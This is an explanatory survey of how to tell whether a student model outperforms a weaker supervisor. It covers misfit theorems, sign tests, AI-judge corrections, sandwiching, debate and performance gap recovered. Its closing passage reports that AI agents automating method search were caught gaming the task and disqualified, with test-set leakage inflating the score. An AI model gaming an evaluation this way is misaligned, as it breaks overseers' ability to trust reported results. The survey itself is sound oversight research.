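The original theorem does not apply to plain yes-or-no answers, because the average of a yes and a no is neither, which violates the convexity condition. If yes is 1 and no is 0, the misfit is the disagreement rate, which is 26% in the running example. The supervisor's error is 20%, so the student's error would have to be −6% or less, which is impossible. The inequality would require the student to be right in every disagreement, but there are more disagreements than supervisor errors.

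Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classifiers that output probabilities. They measure error by cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier more heavily the less probability it gave to the correct answer. Misfit is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ.

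Ordinary classifiers of this kind do not form a convex set either, because usually no single classifier can produce the average of two classifiers' probabilities. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore build the student from a weighted average of *k* classifiers and train it with the usual order of the two models in the divergence reversed. The inequality then holds with an added error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, or √(*c*/*k*) for *c* classes, so halving the error term takes four times as many classifiers. The student must still be able to represent the truth.

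A lower cross-entropy does not guarantee higher accuracy, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju acknowledge. Suppose the supervisor in the running example is 99% confident in every answer and right on 80%, while the student is 75% confident and right on 75%. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the supervisor's is about 0.93 and the student's is about 0.56. The student is much better by this measure but less accurate, since it is right on only 105 of the 260 questions where the two disagree.

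In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments on four text data sets, the smallest GPT-2 model supervised three larger versions, each averaging 100 classifiers. Every student had a lower cross-entropy than its supervisor, and students with more misfit, the disagreement that remained after training, gained more. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so an evaluator who took it as a guaranteed minimum would have overstated the improvement. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this difference to the students being unable to represent the truth exactly, since even students trained on true labels made substantial errors.

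To test this explanation, they replaced the truth with the predictions of the best student trained on true labels, and the misfit then matched the gain more closely. This supports their explanation but does not make the certificate valid. In the two-item example, if the truth is (1, 0.6), the best answer the student can give is (1, 0), which it already gives. Measured against that substitute, the student has no error and the supervisor has an error of 1, so the gain exactly equals the misfit, even though the student is worse than the supervisor when measured against the actual truth.

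In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a bound that requires no condition on where the truth lies. For classifiers that give probabilities, the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. As with accuracy, disagreement limits the size of the difference but doesn't show which model has the lower error.

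### Averaging over many supervisors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes both the convexity condition and the requirement that the truth be in the student's set. Its result is an average over many hypothetical repetitions of the whole process, each with a newly trained supervisor and student. The expected gain equals the expected misfit if each student's answers equal the average of the answers from the supervisors that could have led to it.

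This holds wherever the truth is, because averaging cancels variation between supervisors. But the result describes an average over runs. In the two-item example, suppose the supervisor ends up at (1, 1) in half the runs and (1, −1) in the other half, while the student is always at (1, 0). If the truth is (1, 0.6), the supervisors' errors are 0.16 and 2.56, with an average of 1.36, and the student's error is 0.36. The average gain is 1, equal to the misfit, yet the student is worse than the supervisor at (1, 1). An evaluator with that supervisor would wrongly conclude from the result that the student outperforms it.

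Xu, Yao and colleagues point out that the average supervisor is also generally impossible to compute. They approximate it by combining several supervisors trained on separate data. Students trained on the combined labels had lower errors than students of single supervisors. When a student only approximates the average, the inequality includes an error term that depends on the student's true error, which the evaluator was trying to find out.

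### Mistakes with correct neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the student's improvement to the structure of the data. Suppose a supervisor mislabels a film review but correctly labels a paraphrase of it. A student that treats paraphrases alike cannot copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrase wrong. If most of the mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours like this paraphrase, a student that fits the supervisor's labels well will correct many of the mistakes.

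Their condition, called expansion, quantifies this. Suppose the student gets right a share *x* of the reviews that the supervisor labelled correctly. An expansion of *c* means that at least a share *cx* of the reviews the supervisor mislabelled have a paraphrase among the reviews that both got right. The condition must hold for every student that training might produce. A student that always gives paraphrases the same answer then corrects at least a share *cx* of the supervisor's mistakes.

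The student in the running example has to correct more than 65% of its supervisor's errors to outperform it. Because the student fits the labels well enough, Lang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that *x* is at least 75%. The student is therefore certainly better if *c* is above about 0.87, assuming it is fully consistent across neighbours and the rates are the same for true yeses and true noes. With a *c* of 1, its accuracy would be at least 84%.

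Lang and colleagues prove that expansion can be checked on a finite sample instead of the whole population, but their procedure needs the true label of every item in the sample. It uses the true labels to separate the supervisor's correct labels from its mistakes and to find out where each possible student is right.

The supervisor in the experiment was a crude rule that called film reviews positive if they contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. GPT-4 wrote paraphrases that swapped one word for the other. The experiment also used true labels to train a classifier that checked whether the paraphrases still expressed the original opinion.

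| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Calculated limit on student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's highest error in five runs | 4% | 35% |

The calculation correctly distinguished the reviews on which the student reliably improved from those on which it did not. But the limits in the table are not guarantees, because Lang and colleagues left out the term for students that treat paraphrases inconsistently. They also used the lowest expansion among five trained students, since finding the worst case among all possible students is computationally intractable. They present the check as evidence that their theory describes real data and say it is not currently meant as a practical procedure.

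An evaluator without true labels could still measure how consistently the student labels paraphrases and how often it disagrees with the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor calls nine of ten paraphrases of a review positive and one negative, and the student calls all ten positive. The student has corrected a mistake if the review is positive, but if it is negative, the student has replaced the supervisor's only correct label with a tenth error. The expansion assumption limits how often the second case can occur, but the evaluator sees the same answers in both cases.

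### How far the truth could be

For a particular student and supervisor, these theorems can certify improvement only if the evaluator accepts a premise about the truth, and the unlabelled data fit equally well whether or not that premise holds. The misfit theorem does, however, allow the evaluator to work out how wrong the premise can be before the conclusion fails. Li and Cai do this with a sensitivity analysis. Let *r* be the distance from the truth to the nearest point the student can reach, measured as the square root of the mean squared difference. If the student is at the closest point to the supervisor's labels and its set is convex:

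gain ≥ misfit − 2*r*√misfit

The student is certainly better if *r* is less than half the distance between the student and the supervisor. In the two-item example, this requires the truth to be within 0.5 of the horizontal axis. If a student's answers typically differ from its supervisor's by 0.2, the misfit is 0.04 and *r* must be below 0.1 to guarantee improvement. If *r* is at most 0.05, the gain is at least 0.02.

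An evaluator might estimate *r* by training the same kind of student on true labels for similar tasks and measuring the error that remains. This assumes that the new task is no harder for the student to represent than those tasks.

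## How many trusted labels settle the comparison?

An evaluator who does not want to rely on an assumption about the truth can collect some trusted labels instead. The number needed depends heavily on which items the evaluator labels. Labeling items on which the student and supervisor give the same answer does not help compare them, so the evaluator should label only a random sample of the disagreements.

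### Counting wins

On yes-or-no items, a student that is no better than its supervisor is right in at most half of their disagreements. The sign test therefore takes a random sample of disagreements and compares the student with a fair coin tossed once for each. The evaluator sets a threshold that the number of heads would reach at most 5% of the time, and certifies the student if it is right at least that many times. When used to compare two treatments or classifiers on the same cases, this is called McNemar's test. It needs a random sample and correct labels, but no assumption about how either labeller errs.

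Suppose the student in the running example has 90% accuracy and its errors are independent of the supervisor's. Only the student is right on 180 items and only the supervisor is right on 80, so the student wins 69% of the disagreements. With 40 labeled disagreements, it has to win at least 26, which a fair coin would do 4% of the time. This student does it 78% of the time, and two more labels bring the power just above the usual target of 80%, so about 40 labels are enough. An evaluator who chose items at random from all 1,000 would need about 155 labels, because only 26% of the items would be disagreements.

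In *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, medical researchers Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) similarly reduce the labels needed to validate an updated model by concentrating on cases where it differs from the old one. Unlike the sign test, their method assumes that the old model's known performance carries over to the new data.

Let *q* be the share of disagreements that the student wins. For a 5% limit on false certificates and 80% power, the usual approximation is:

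labelled disagreements needed ≈ ((1.645 + 1.683 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (2*q* − 1))²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit and the 1.683 from the 80% power. For randomly chosen items, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that depends on the disagreement rate *d* and the student's lead. With the same limits it becomes:

random items needed ≈ 6.18 × (*d* − lead²) / lead²

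The table applies both to a disagreement rate of 26%.

| Student's lead | Disagreements it wins | Labels if spent on disagreements | Labels if spent on random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 69% | 40 | 155 |
| 5 points | 60% | 165 | 640 |
| 2 points | 54% | 1,040 | 4,000 |
| 1 point | 52% | 4,200 | 16,000 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of trusted labels needed. With a two-point lead, the evaluator needs trusted labels for 1,040 items on which the two labellers disagree. The 1,000 items don't contain that many disagreements, so the evaluator has to collect both labellers' answers to about 4,000 items. Those answers are cheap to collect, but the trusted labels may be expensive.

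If the evaluator cares only about these 1,000 items, labeling the 260 disagreements settles the comparison with certainty. Fewer labels are often enough. Kuboyama gives a rule for stopping as soon as the remaining labels cannot change the winner, which here means when the student has won 131 disagreements. A student that wins 180 of the 260 would reach that point after about 190 labels on average.

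For a given lead, a student that rarely disagrees with its supervisor is easier to certify. A student that disagrees on 13% of items and leads by five points wins 69% of its disagreements, the same share as the student above, so it also needs about 40 labels. More generally, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates the sample size for a paired comparison from how often the two models disagree, without a separate term for benchmark difficulty.

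A large test can therefore provide little evidence. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two ways of choosing frames from a video on 200 questions. Only 35 questions were answered correctly by one method and incorrectly by the other, with 18 favoring one method and 17 the other. With 35 such questions, a two-sided test would have had 80% power only if the methods' accuracies differed by at least 8.3 percentage points. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, raised the number of paired prompts in its refusal test from 30 to 50 for the same reason. Even with 50 pairs, the test could reliably detect a three-to-one imbalance only if the two prompts produced different outcomes in about 30 of them.

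### What can spoil the test

It is safe to decide how many labels to buy by looking at the number of disagreements. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (Schepers, Brannath and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a medical trial comparing two operations for childhood glaucoma. Partway through, the researchers may count the patients for whom the operations had different outcomes, and enlarge the trial if there are too few. The limit on false positives still holds as long as they do not look at which operation did better.

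An evaluator who checks the student's wins after every label and stops as soon as the student is far enough ahead gets many chances to be misled by a lucky run. Special tests allow continuous checking, but in Kotawala's analysis they required a threshold about twice as high.

The items also have to be independent. If 40 disagreements come from four patients with ten scans each, one unusual patient could change the result. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four gaps were too small for the test to detect with 80% power. When the analysis allowed for correlation between questions in the same subject, six were too small.

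With more than two possible answers, the student and supervisor can disagree and both be wrong, and labels for those cases don't help compare them. In the earlier example, the student is right in 30% of disagreements, the supervisor in 20%, and neither in the rest. The student therefore wins 60% of the disagreements where one of them is right. The test needs about 150 such disagreements, which takes about 300 labels because they make up only half of all disagreements.

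Passing the test also gives only a rough estimate of the lead. In the running example, a student that wins 28 of 40 disagreements has an estimated lead of 10.4 points, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 17 points. An evaluator who wants to know how much better the student is, or its absolute accuracy, needs more labels.

### When accuracy is not the measure

Shared answers do not always cancel out under measures other than accuracy. A hospital that screens for a rare disease may prefer F1 to accuracy, because a classifier that always answers no would be highly accurate but useless. F1 is twice the number of correct yeses, divided by the number of patients who have the disease plus the number of yeses the classifier gave. A correct yes that two classifiers share adds the same amount to both numerators, but if one classifier gives more yeses than the other, the denominators differ, so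 the shared answer contributes different amounts to their F1 scores.

In the earlier ten-item example, the labels on three disagreements did not settle which classifier had the higher F1. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues show that also knowing that exactly four of the ten true answers are yes does not settle it. Three of those four items are outside the disagreements, and they could be items that both classifiers called yes or items that both called no.

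This November 2026 study measured how often the problem arises, using 3,200 pairs of classifiers on tasks such as predicting diabetes and detecting malware. The classifiers in each pair labelled 500 items and disagreed on about 55 on average. Trusted labels for those disagreements would settle which classifier was more accurate. Settling which had the higher F1 took about 121 trusted labels in total, even with the best of three orders for choosing further items. An evaluator willing to accept a classifier whose F1 was at most 0.01 below the other's needed about 75. Labels for the disagreements alone were enough to make that looser choice in 79% of comparisons.

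The disagreements do decide the F1 ranking when both classifiers make the same number of positive predictions, because the denominators are then equal. Measures that depend on confidence can require many more labels. In Kuboyama's comparisons under such a measure, determining the winner required labels for 56 to 57% of all items on average, even for someone who knew in advance which labels would be most useful.

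### Correcting cheap verdicts with a few labels

An evaluator with a small budget may also have an AI judge that can mark any number of answers. Its verdicts are biased, but a few trusted labels can measure the bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. To estimate the student's accuracy, the evaluator calculates:

estimate = judge's score on the large set + average of (true result − judge's verdict) on the labelled set

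A true result is 1 if the student is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the verdicts use the same scale.

Suppose the supervisor's own answers serve as the judge, and the student matches them on 74% of a million items. On 100 items with trusted labels, the student matches the supervisor on 74 but is right on 90. Adding this 16-point difference to the 74% from the million items gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided the labelled items are a random sample from the same population.

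The corrected estimate is right on average but can still be imprecise, because the correction comes from only 100 items. In this example, the gap between verdict and truth varies more from item to item (variance 0.174) than the true results do (0.09). The evaluator would do better to ignore the judge's verdicts and use the 90 out of 100 from the trusted labels.

A later version avoids this by weighting the judge's verdicts, and the evaluator chooses the weight that minimises the estimate's variance. With that weight, the verdicts cannot make the estimate less precise. Here the weight is about 0.28, and combining the verdicts with the 100 trusted labels gives an estimate about as precise as one from 120 trusted labels alone.

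### Why a weaker judge can at most halve the cost

The value of the judge depends on *ρ*, the correlation between its verdicts and the true results. With unlimited verdicts, the trusted labels are worth more by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better when the evaluator chooses at random which items to label and treats the judge as a black box. They also prove that *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the student. The judge's verdicts can therefore at most halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many verdicts there are.

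Counting errors explains the limit. Suppose a student gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and the judge marking them is no more accurate than the student. The judge then makes at least 10 mistakes. At best, it catches all 10 of the student's errors but also rejects 10 correct answers, so half of its rejections are wrong. In this best case *ρ*² is 0.44, and 100 trusted labels are worth 180. As the student's errors become rarer, *ρ*² approaches one half and the factor approaches two.

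A judge that makes the same mistakes as the student helps much less. If the student is right wherever the judge is, as in the case where weak judges reverse rankings, the judge marks all of the student's wrong answers to yes-or-no questions as correct. Dorner and colleagues show that the factor is then at most 1.125. For a supervisor with 80% accuracy and a student with 90%, it is only about 1.01.

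In practice, the savings in labels were often well below a factor of two. On MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the factor stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a plain verdict always helped on MMLU, though the factor stayed below two when Llama-3.1-405B judged a stronger model.

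Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can save more trusted labels if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the student, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A judge that is weaker than the student overall may also be stronger in some subjects, and could save more labels there. They checked the 57 subjects of MMLU, with GPT-4 judging two stronger models, and found none in which the judge reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two.

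Another way to reduce the number of trusted labels is to choose which items to label. The theorem assumes random sampling, and concentrating on disagreements between the student and supervisor cut the labels needed in the running example from 155 to 40. But the limit also applies within the disagreements. The student wins 69% of them in this example, so a judge counts as no more accurate than the student if it picks the winner at most 69% of the time. If a judge picks the winner exactly that often, whichever side is right, using its verdicts reduces the 40 labels to about 35.

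### Correcting for the judge's error rates

A different correction starts from how the judge errs. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

accuracy = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

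Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the student is 90% accurate and the supervisor 80%, the judge passes 84% of the student's answers and 78% of the supervisor's, so the student's ten-point lead shrinks to six. The formula corrects the student's pass rate to (0.84 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 90%, and the supervisor's to 80%.

The evaluator has to estimate the two rates from trusted labels, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies any error in the estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives a confidence interval that accounts for this error. The researchers simulated a judge with these rates, 1,000 verdicts and 200 trusted labels. Their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw verdicts almost always missed it, except when the true accuracy was near a few values.

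The evaluator could also use the 200 labels to measure the student's accuracy directly, without a judge. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where the student is right half the time. For a student with 90% accuracy, the threshold is about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task for the judge.

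The formula has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the answers with trusted labels are easier or harder than the unlabelled ones. It needs only the judge's two error rates to be the same on both sets, whereas prediction-powered inference can be biased if the student's accuracy differs between them. An evaluator could also measure the judge once and reuse the rates for every model, but only if the rates don't change from model to model.

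Reusing them can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose the evaluator measures the judge above on the supervisor's answers, but the judge passes only 80% of the student's correct answers because their reasoning is unfamiliar. The judge then passes 75% of all the student's answers, and the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 75%. The student is ten points ahead of its supervisor but appears five points behind.

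Fiedler found such a failure in the biology comparison mentioned earlier, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5 but the raw verdicts put it behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the result worse. Gemma 3 then appeared 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded the true difference. Estimating the rates separately for each model avoided this mistake but made the intervals too wide to be useful.

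A weighted form of prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, did better. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but its estimated lead of about 14 or 15 points was too large. An error in the judge's rates distorts only one score when an evaluator marks a single model, but in a comparison it can distort the two scores by different amounts, and the lead may be smaller than the distortion. Fiedler recommends checking that the judge treats both models alike before using the same rates for both. This check requires trusted labels for both models' answers, which reduces the saving.

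Not knowing the judge's error rates can greatly reduce a test's power. *Noisy but Valid* compared several certification methods using 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, and all had less power than a test given the exact error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce the problem by restricting the rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This cut the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they treated the judge's confident and hesitant verdicts separately, but at the expense of some bias. A smaller average error is useful for monitoring a model but does not by itself limit the chance of a false certificate.

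### Using several models' answers

Methods that make stronger assumptions can need fewer labels. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka et al., 2025) combines a few labels with the probabilities that several classifiers give to many unlabelled items. Items with different true answers tend to form different clusters. The unlabelled data show where the clusters are, and the labels help to show which answer each cluster represents. The method then estimates how likely each unlabelled item is to have each true answer, and uses those estimates to score the classifiers.

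With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled items, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points across five tasks in medicine, content moderation and chemistry. The closest competing method was off by 3.4 points. Using the labels alone gave an error 5.6 times as large with 20 labels and 1.6 times as large with 100.

These gains are much larger than a factor of two in labels, but they do not contradict Dorner and colleagues' theorem, which covers unbiased methods that draw on one judge's verdicts. Shanmugam and colleagues use several classifiers and rely on the clusters matching the true answers. As with the latent class models described earlier, a mistake that most of the classifiers shared could mislead the method, and 20 labels might include only one or two items that revealed it. An average error of 1.5 points is small compared with a ten-point lead but not with a two-point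 one. A sensible use of the method would be to decide whether a student is promising enough to justify a proper sign test.

### When the trusted labels contain errors

So far we have assumed that the trusted labels are correct, but the people who supply them also make mistakes. The harm to the comparison depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether they favour the student or the supervisor.

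Suppose a random 20% of the trusted labels are wrong, regardless of which labeller is right. A student that really wins 69% of the disagreements then appears to win 62%. It keeps most of the wins it deserves and gains a few that it doesn't. Detecting the smaller margin takes about 115 labels instead of 40. An error rate of 10% would raise the number to about 63, and 30% to about 260. For small leads, an error rate of *e* multiplies the cost by:

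1 / (1 − 2*e*)²

With enough labels, random errors below 50% cannot reverse the result. If the student and supervisor are equally accurate, each still appears to win half the time, so the 5% limit on false certificates holds. This is why the judge described earlier could rank models well despite its random errors.

Errors shared with the supervisor are much more harmful. Suppose the student again wins 180 of the 260 disagreements, and the trusted labeller repeats 52 of the supervisor's mistakes there but gets everything else right. Those 52 errors are also 20% of the disagreements, but now they all count against the student, which appears to win 128 and lose 132. The labeller is about 95% accurate over the 1,000 items, yet these errors reverse the result, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the wrong result look more certain.

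A mistake like this leads the evaluator to reject a good student, but it cannot produce a false certificate, whereas errors the labeller shares with the student can. Suppose the student has 75% accuracy and wins only 105 of its 260 disagreements with the supervisor, and the labeller repeats 60 of the student's mistakes in the other 155. The student then appears to win 165 of the 260, and a test with 40 labels certifies it about half the time, although it is five points less accurate than its supervisor. This might happen if the labeller had consulted the student, or a similar model, before answering.

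The evaluator can remove one cause of shared errors by hiding both answers until the labeller has decided. Hiding them does not help if the labeller learned the same misconception as the supervisor or the student. A second labeller with different training might expose the misconception, but only on items where that training leads to the right answer.

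## How do sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments measure improvement?

Most of what researchers know about students that outperform their supervisors comes from tasks that somebody can already grade. The weak-to-strong experiments described earlier use small models as supervisors, while sandwiching experiments usually use people who lack some of the skill the task requires.

### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed choosing a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than experts. Researchers then look for ways to help the less capable people reproduce the experts' judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, they train a model to translate between English and French using feedback from people who are fluent in both. They then try to get equally good translations using only people who are fluent in one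 language and have at most a dictionary for the other.

Experts must not take part until the end of the experiment. In the discussion of the proposal, Cotra endorsed a reader's condition that they be "completely and totally absent from the training process". Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, also ban the use of anything experts have written. For example, people trying to get good medical advice from a model may not consult a clinician or the medical literature. If they could, their success would reveal little about tasks that have no experts.

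Bowman and colleagues describe sandwiching as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and the experts grade it only after that. In the outer loop, the researchers use the grades to improve the technique and start again. They hope to find a technique that works on the first attempt, without any grades. The non-experts' decision that the model is good enough resembles a certificate, and the experts' grades show how often that decision is wrong.

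Researchers still use this design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-expert users guide a model as it writes software requirements, and an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates the result.

### People working with a model

Bowman and colleagues ran an early trial of a much simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced expert graders. One task used exam questions from MMLU. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, and gave participants five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Five hired participants worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

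| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, choosing the best of 20 lines of reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The table covers four of the five participants on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded the fifth, who did far better alone than the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and also beat the model. This fits the design, because someone who beats the model isn't a weak supervisor, but the researchers needed the answer key to identify whom to exclude.

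Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. They don't seem to have learned much from this, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But it meant they didn't have to do the hardest part of real supervision, which is deciding without an answer key whether their way of using the model is reliable. Their confidence would have been a poor guide, since only 81% of their answers were right on the 84 MMLU questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%.

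The teams did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggest that part of the gain on MMLU may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. This could improve scores even if people had not learned to catch the model's mistakes. Participants who had more than one exchange with the model about an MMLU question were less likely to get it right, although harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

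A made-up example shows how much this strategy can achieve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 47.5%. The model is right on 60% of the questions the person knows and 60% of the others. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the team is right on 72%. That is 12 points better than the model alone, although the person can't judge any of the answers they accepted. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

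Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which this strategy would be less useful. They gave 192 people two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The model's direct answers were correct for three of the four questions each person answered. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its direct answers.

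Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped on the questions that the model got wrong, but it did not reliably improve accuracy overall. In a second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes per question researching the model's answers online. They became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. A sandwiching experiment should therefore compare the supervisors' results with the results of always trusting the model, as well as with what the supervisors could do alone.

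### Models overseeing models

Using models as supervisors makes it easier to run many trials. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged whether stronger models had solved programming problems and visual puzzles. Test programs and hidden solutions provided the true labels. Some judges read only the solver's defence of its solution, while others also read the views of a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solver.

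Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, including one in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. It raised the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions by 7 to 16 points. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. In the pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis about why the critic helped, because they tested only five pairings.

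Elasky and colleagues suggest checking both conditions before relying on the method. An evaluator can see in the transcripts whether the judge checks the critic's claims. But finding out whether the critic is more accurate than the judge means comparing a stronger labeller with a weaker one, which is the original problem. They could make that comparison because they had true labels, and they have not tested the method on tasks that no program can grade.

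### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues designed their experiments to show both whether a student outperforms its supervisor and how much of the student's potential the training brings out. For the language tasks, they split each training set in half and trained a small model, the supervisor, on one half with true labels. The supervisor then labelled the other half, and a large model, the student, trained on those labels. Questions that shared a passage or premise went into the same half, so the supervisor did not label near-copies of items it had trained on. For chess, the supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles, the student on another 50,000, and the test used 5,000 more.

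They also trained the large model on true labels. The resulting model is called the ceiling, because it shows roughly how well the student could have done with perfect supervision. After scoring all three models on the test set, they calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor in the running example is right on 80% of items, the student on 90% and the ceiling on 95%. The student has closed 10 points of a 15-point gap, so the PGR is 0.67. If the student is right on only 75%, the PGR is −0.33. If the ceiling is more accurate than the supervisor, the PGR is positive exactly when the student is too. Without trusted labels, the student's accuracy in the running example could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Even with a known ceiling of 95%, the PGR could then be anywhere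 from −1.73 to 0.93.

A PGR does not show how far the student is ahead of its supervisor. With a supervisor at 80%, a PGR of 0.5 could mean a lead of 7.5 points if the ceiling is 95%, or one point if the ceiling is 82%. In the second case, a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy would change the PGR by 0.5. A PGR of 1 means only that the student has matched the ceiling's accuracy, which may itself be low.

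Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Training the student to trust its own confident answers raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the largest gap in size |
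| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were closer in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Chat preferences | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Training the student on the text of the responses first, without the preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, which is good evidence that the effect is common. But none of the methods for increasing the students' gains worked on all three kinds of task. For example, passing labels up through intermediate models helped in chess, but helped little on the language tasks and not at all on chat preferences.

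### Where true labels enter

The experiments by Burns and colleagues depend on true labels at several points before the final scoring.

| Stage | How the researchers used true labels | What an evaluator without them could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | To balance the yes and no answers in the language tasks | Take the items as they come |
| Creating the supervisor | To train the small model | Use an existing model or a person |
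| Choosing a method | To score methods repeatedly during development | Choose a method on other tasks that have true labels |
| Deciding when to stop training | In comparison runs that they call "cheating" | Use the supervisor's labels, or a fixed length of training |
| Creating the ceiling | To train the large model | Nothing equivalent |
| Testing | To score the supervisor, student and ceiling | Nothing equivalent |

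An evaluator without true labels can still train a student using a method that has worked elsewhere. The evaluator cannot measure the ceiling, but does not need it to decide whether the student is better than the supervisor. That decision requires test scores, which cannot be computed without true labels.

Experiments can also rely on true labels more than their descriptions suggest. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) examined methods that are supposed to train language classifiers from weak labels alone. Many of them used a substantial number of clean labels to decide when to stop training and make similar choices. Training directly on those clean labels gave better results in almost all cases, and for most data sets little more than ten labels per class were enough. Some of the success that researchers had attributed to weak supervision therefore depended on labels that an evaluator without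 ground truth would not have.

### Nine agents and one test set

Choosing a method by hand is slow, so Wen and colleagues gave the job to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was one with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours and costing about $18,000.

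The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so information about the hidden labels could leak into the choice of method. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. Anthropic says in its April 2026 summary of the study that the researchers disqualified the entries in which they caught agents gaming the task, but the 0.97 was still measured on data that helped select the method.

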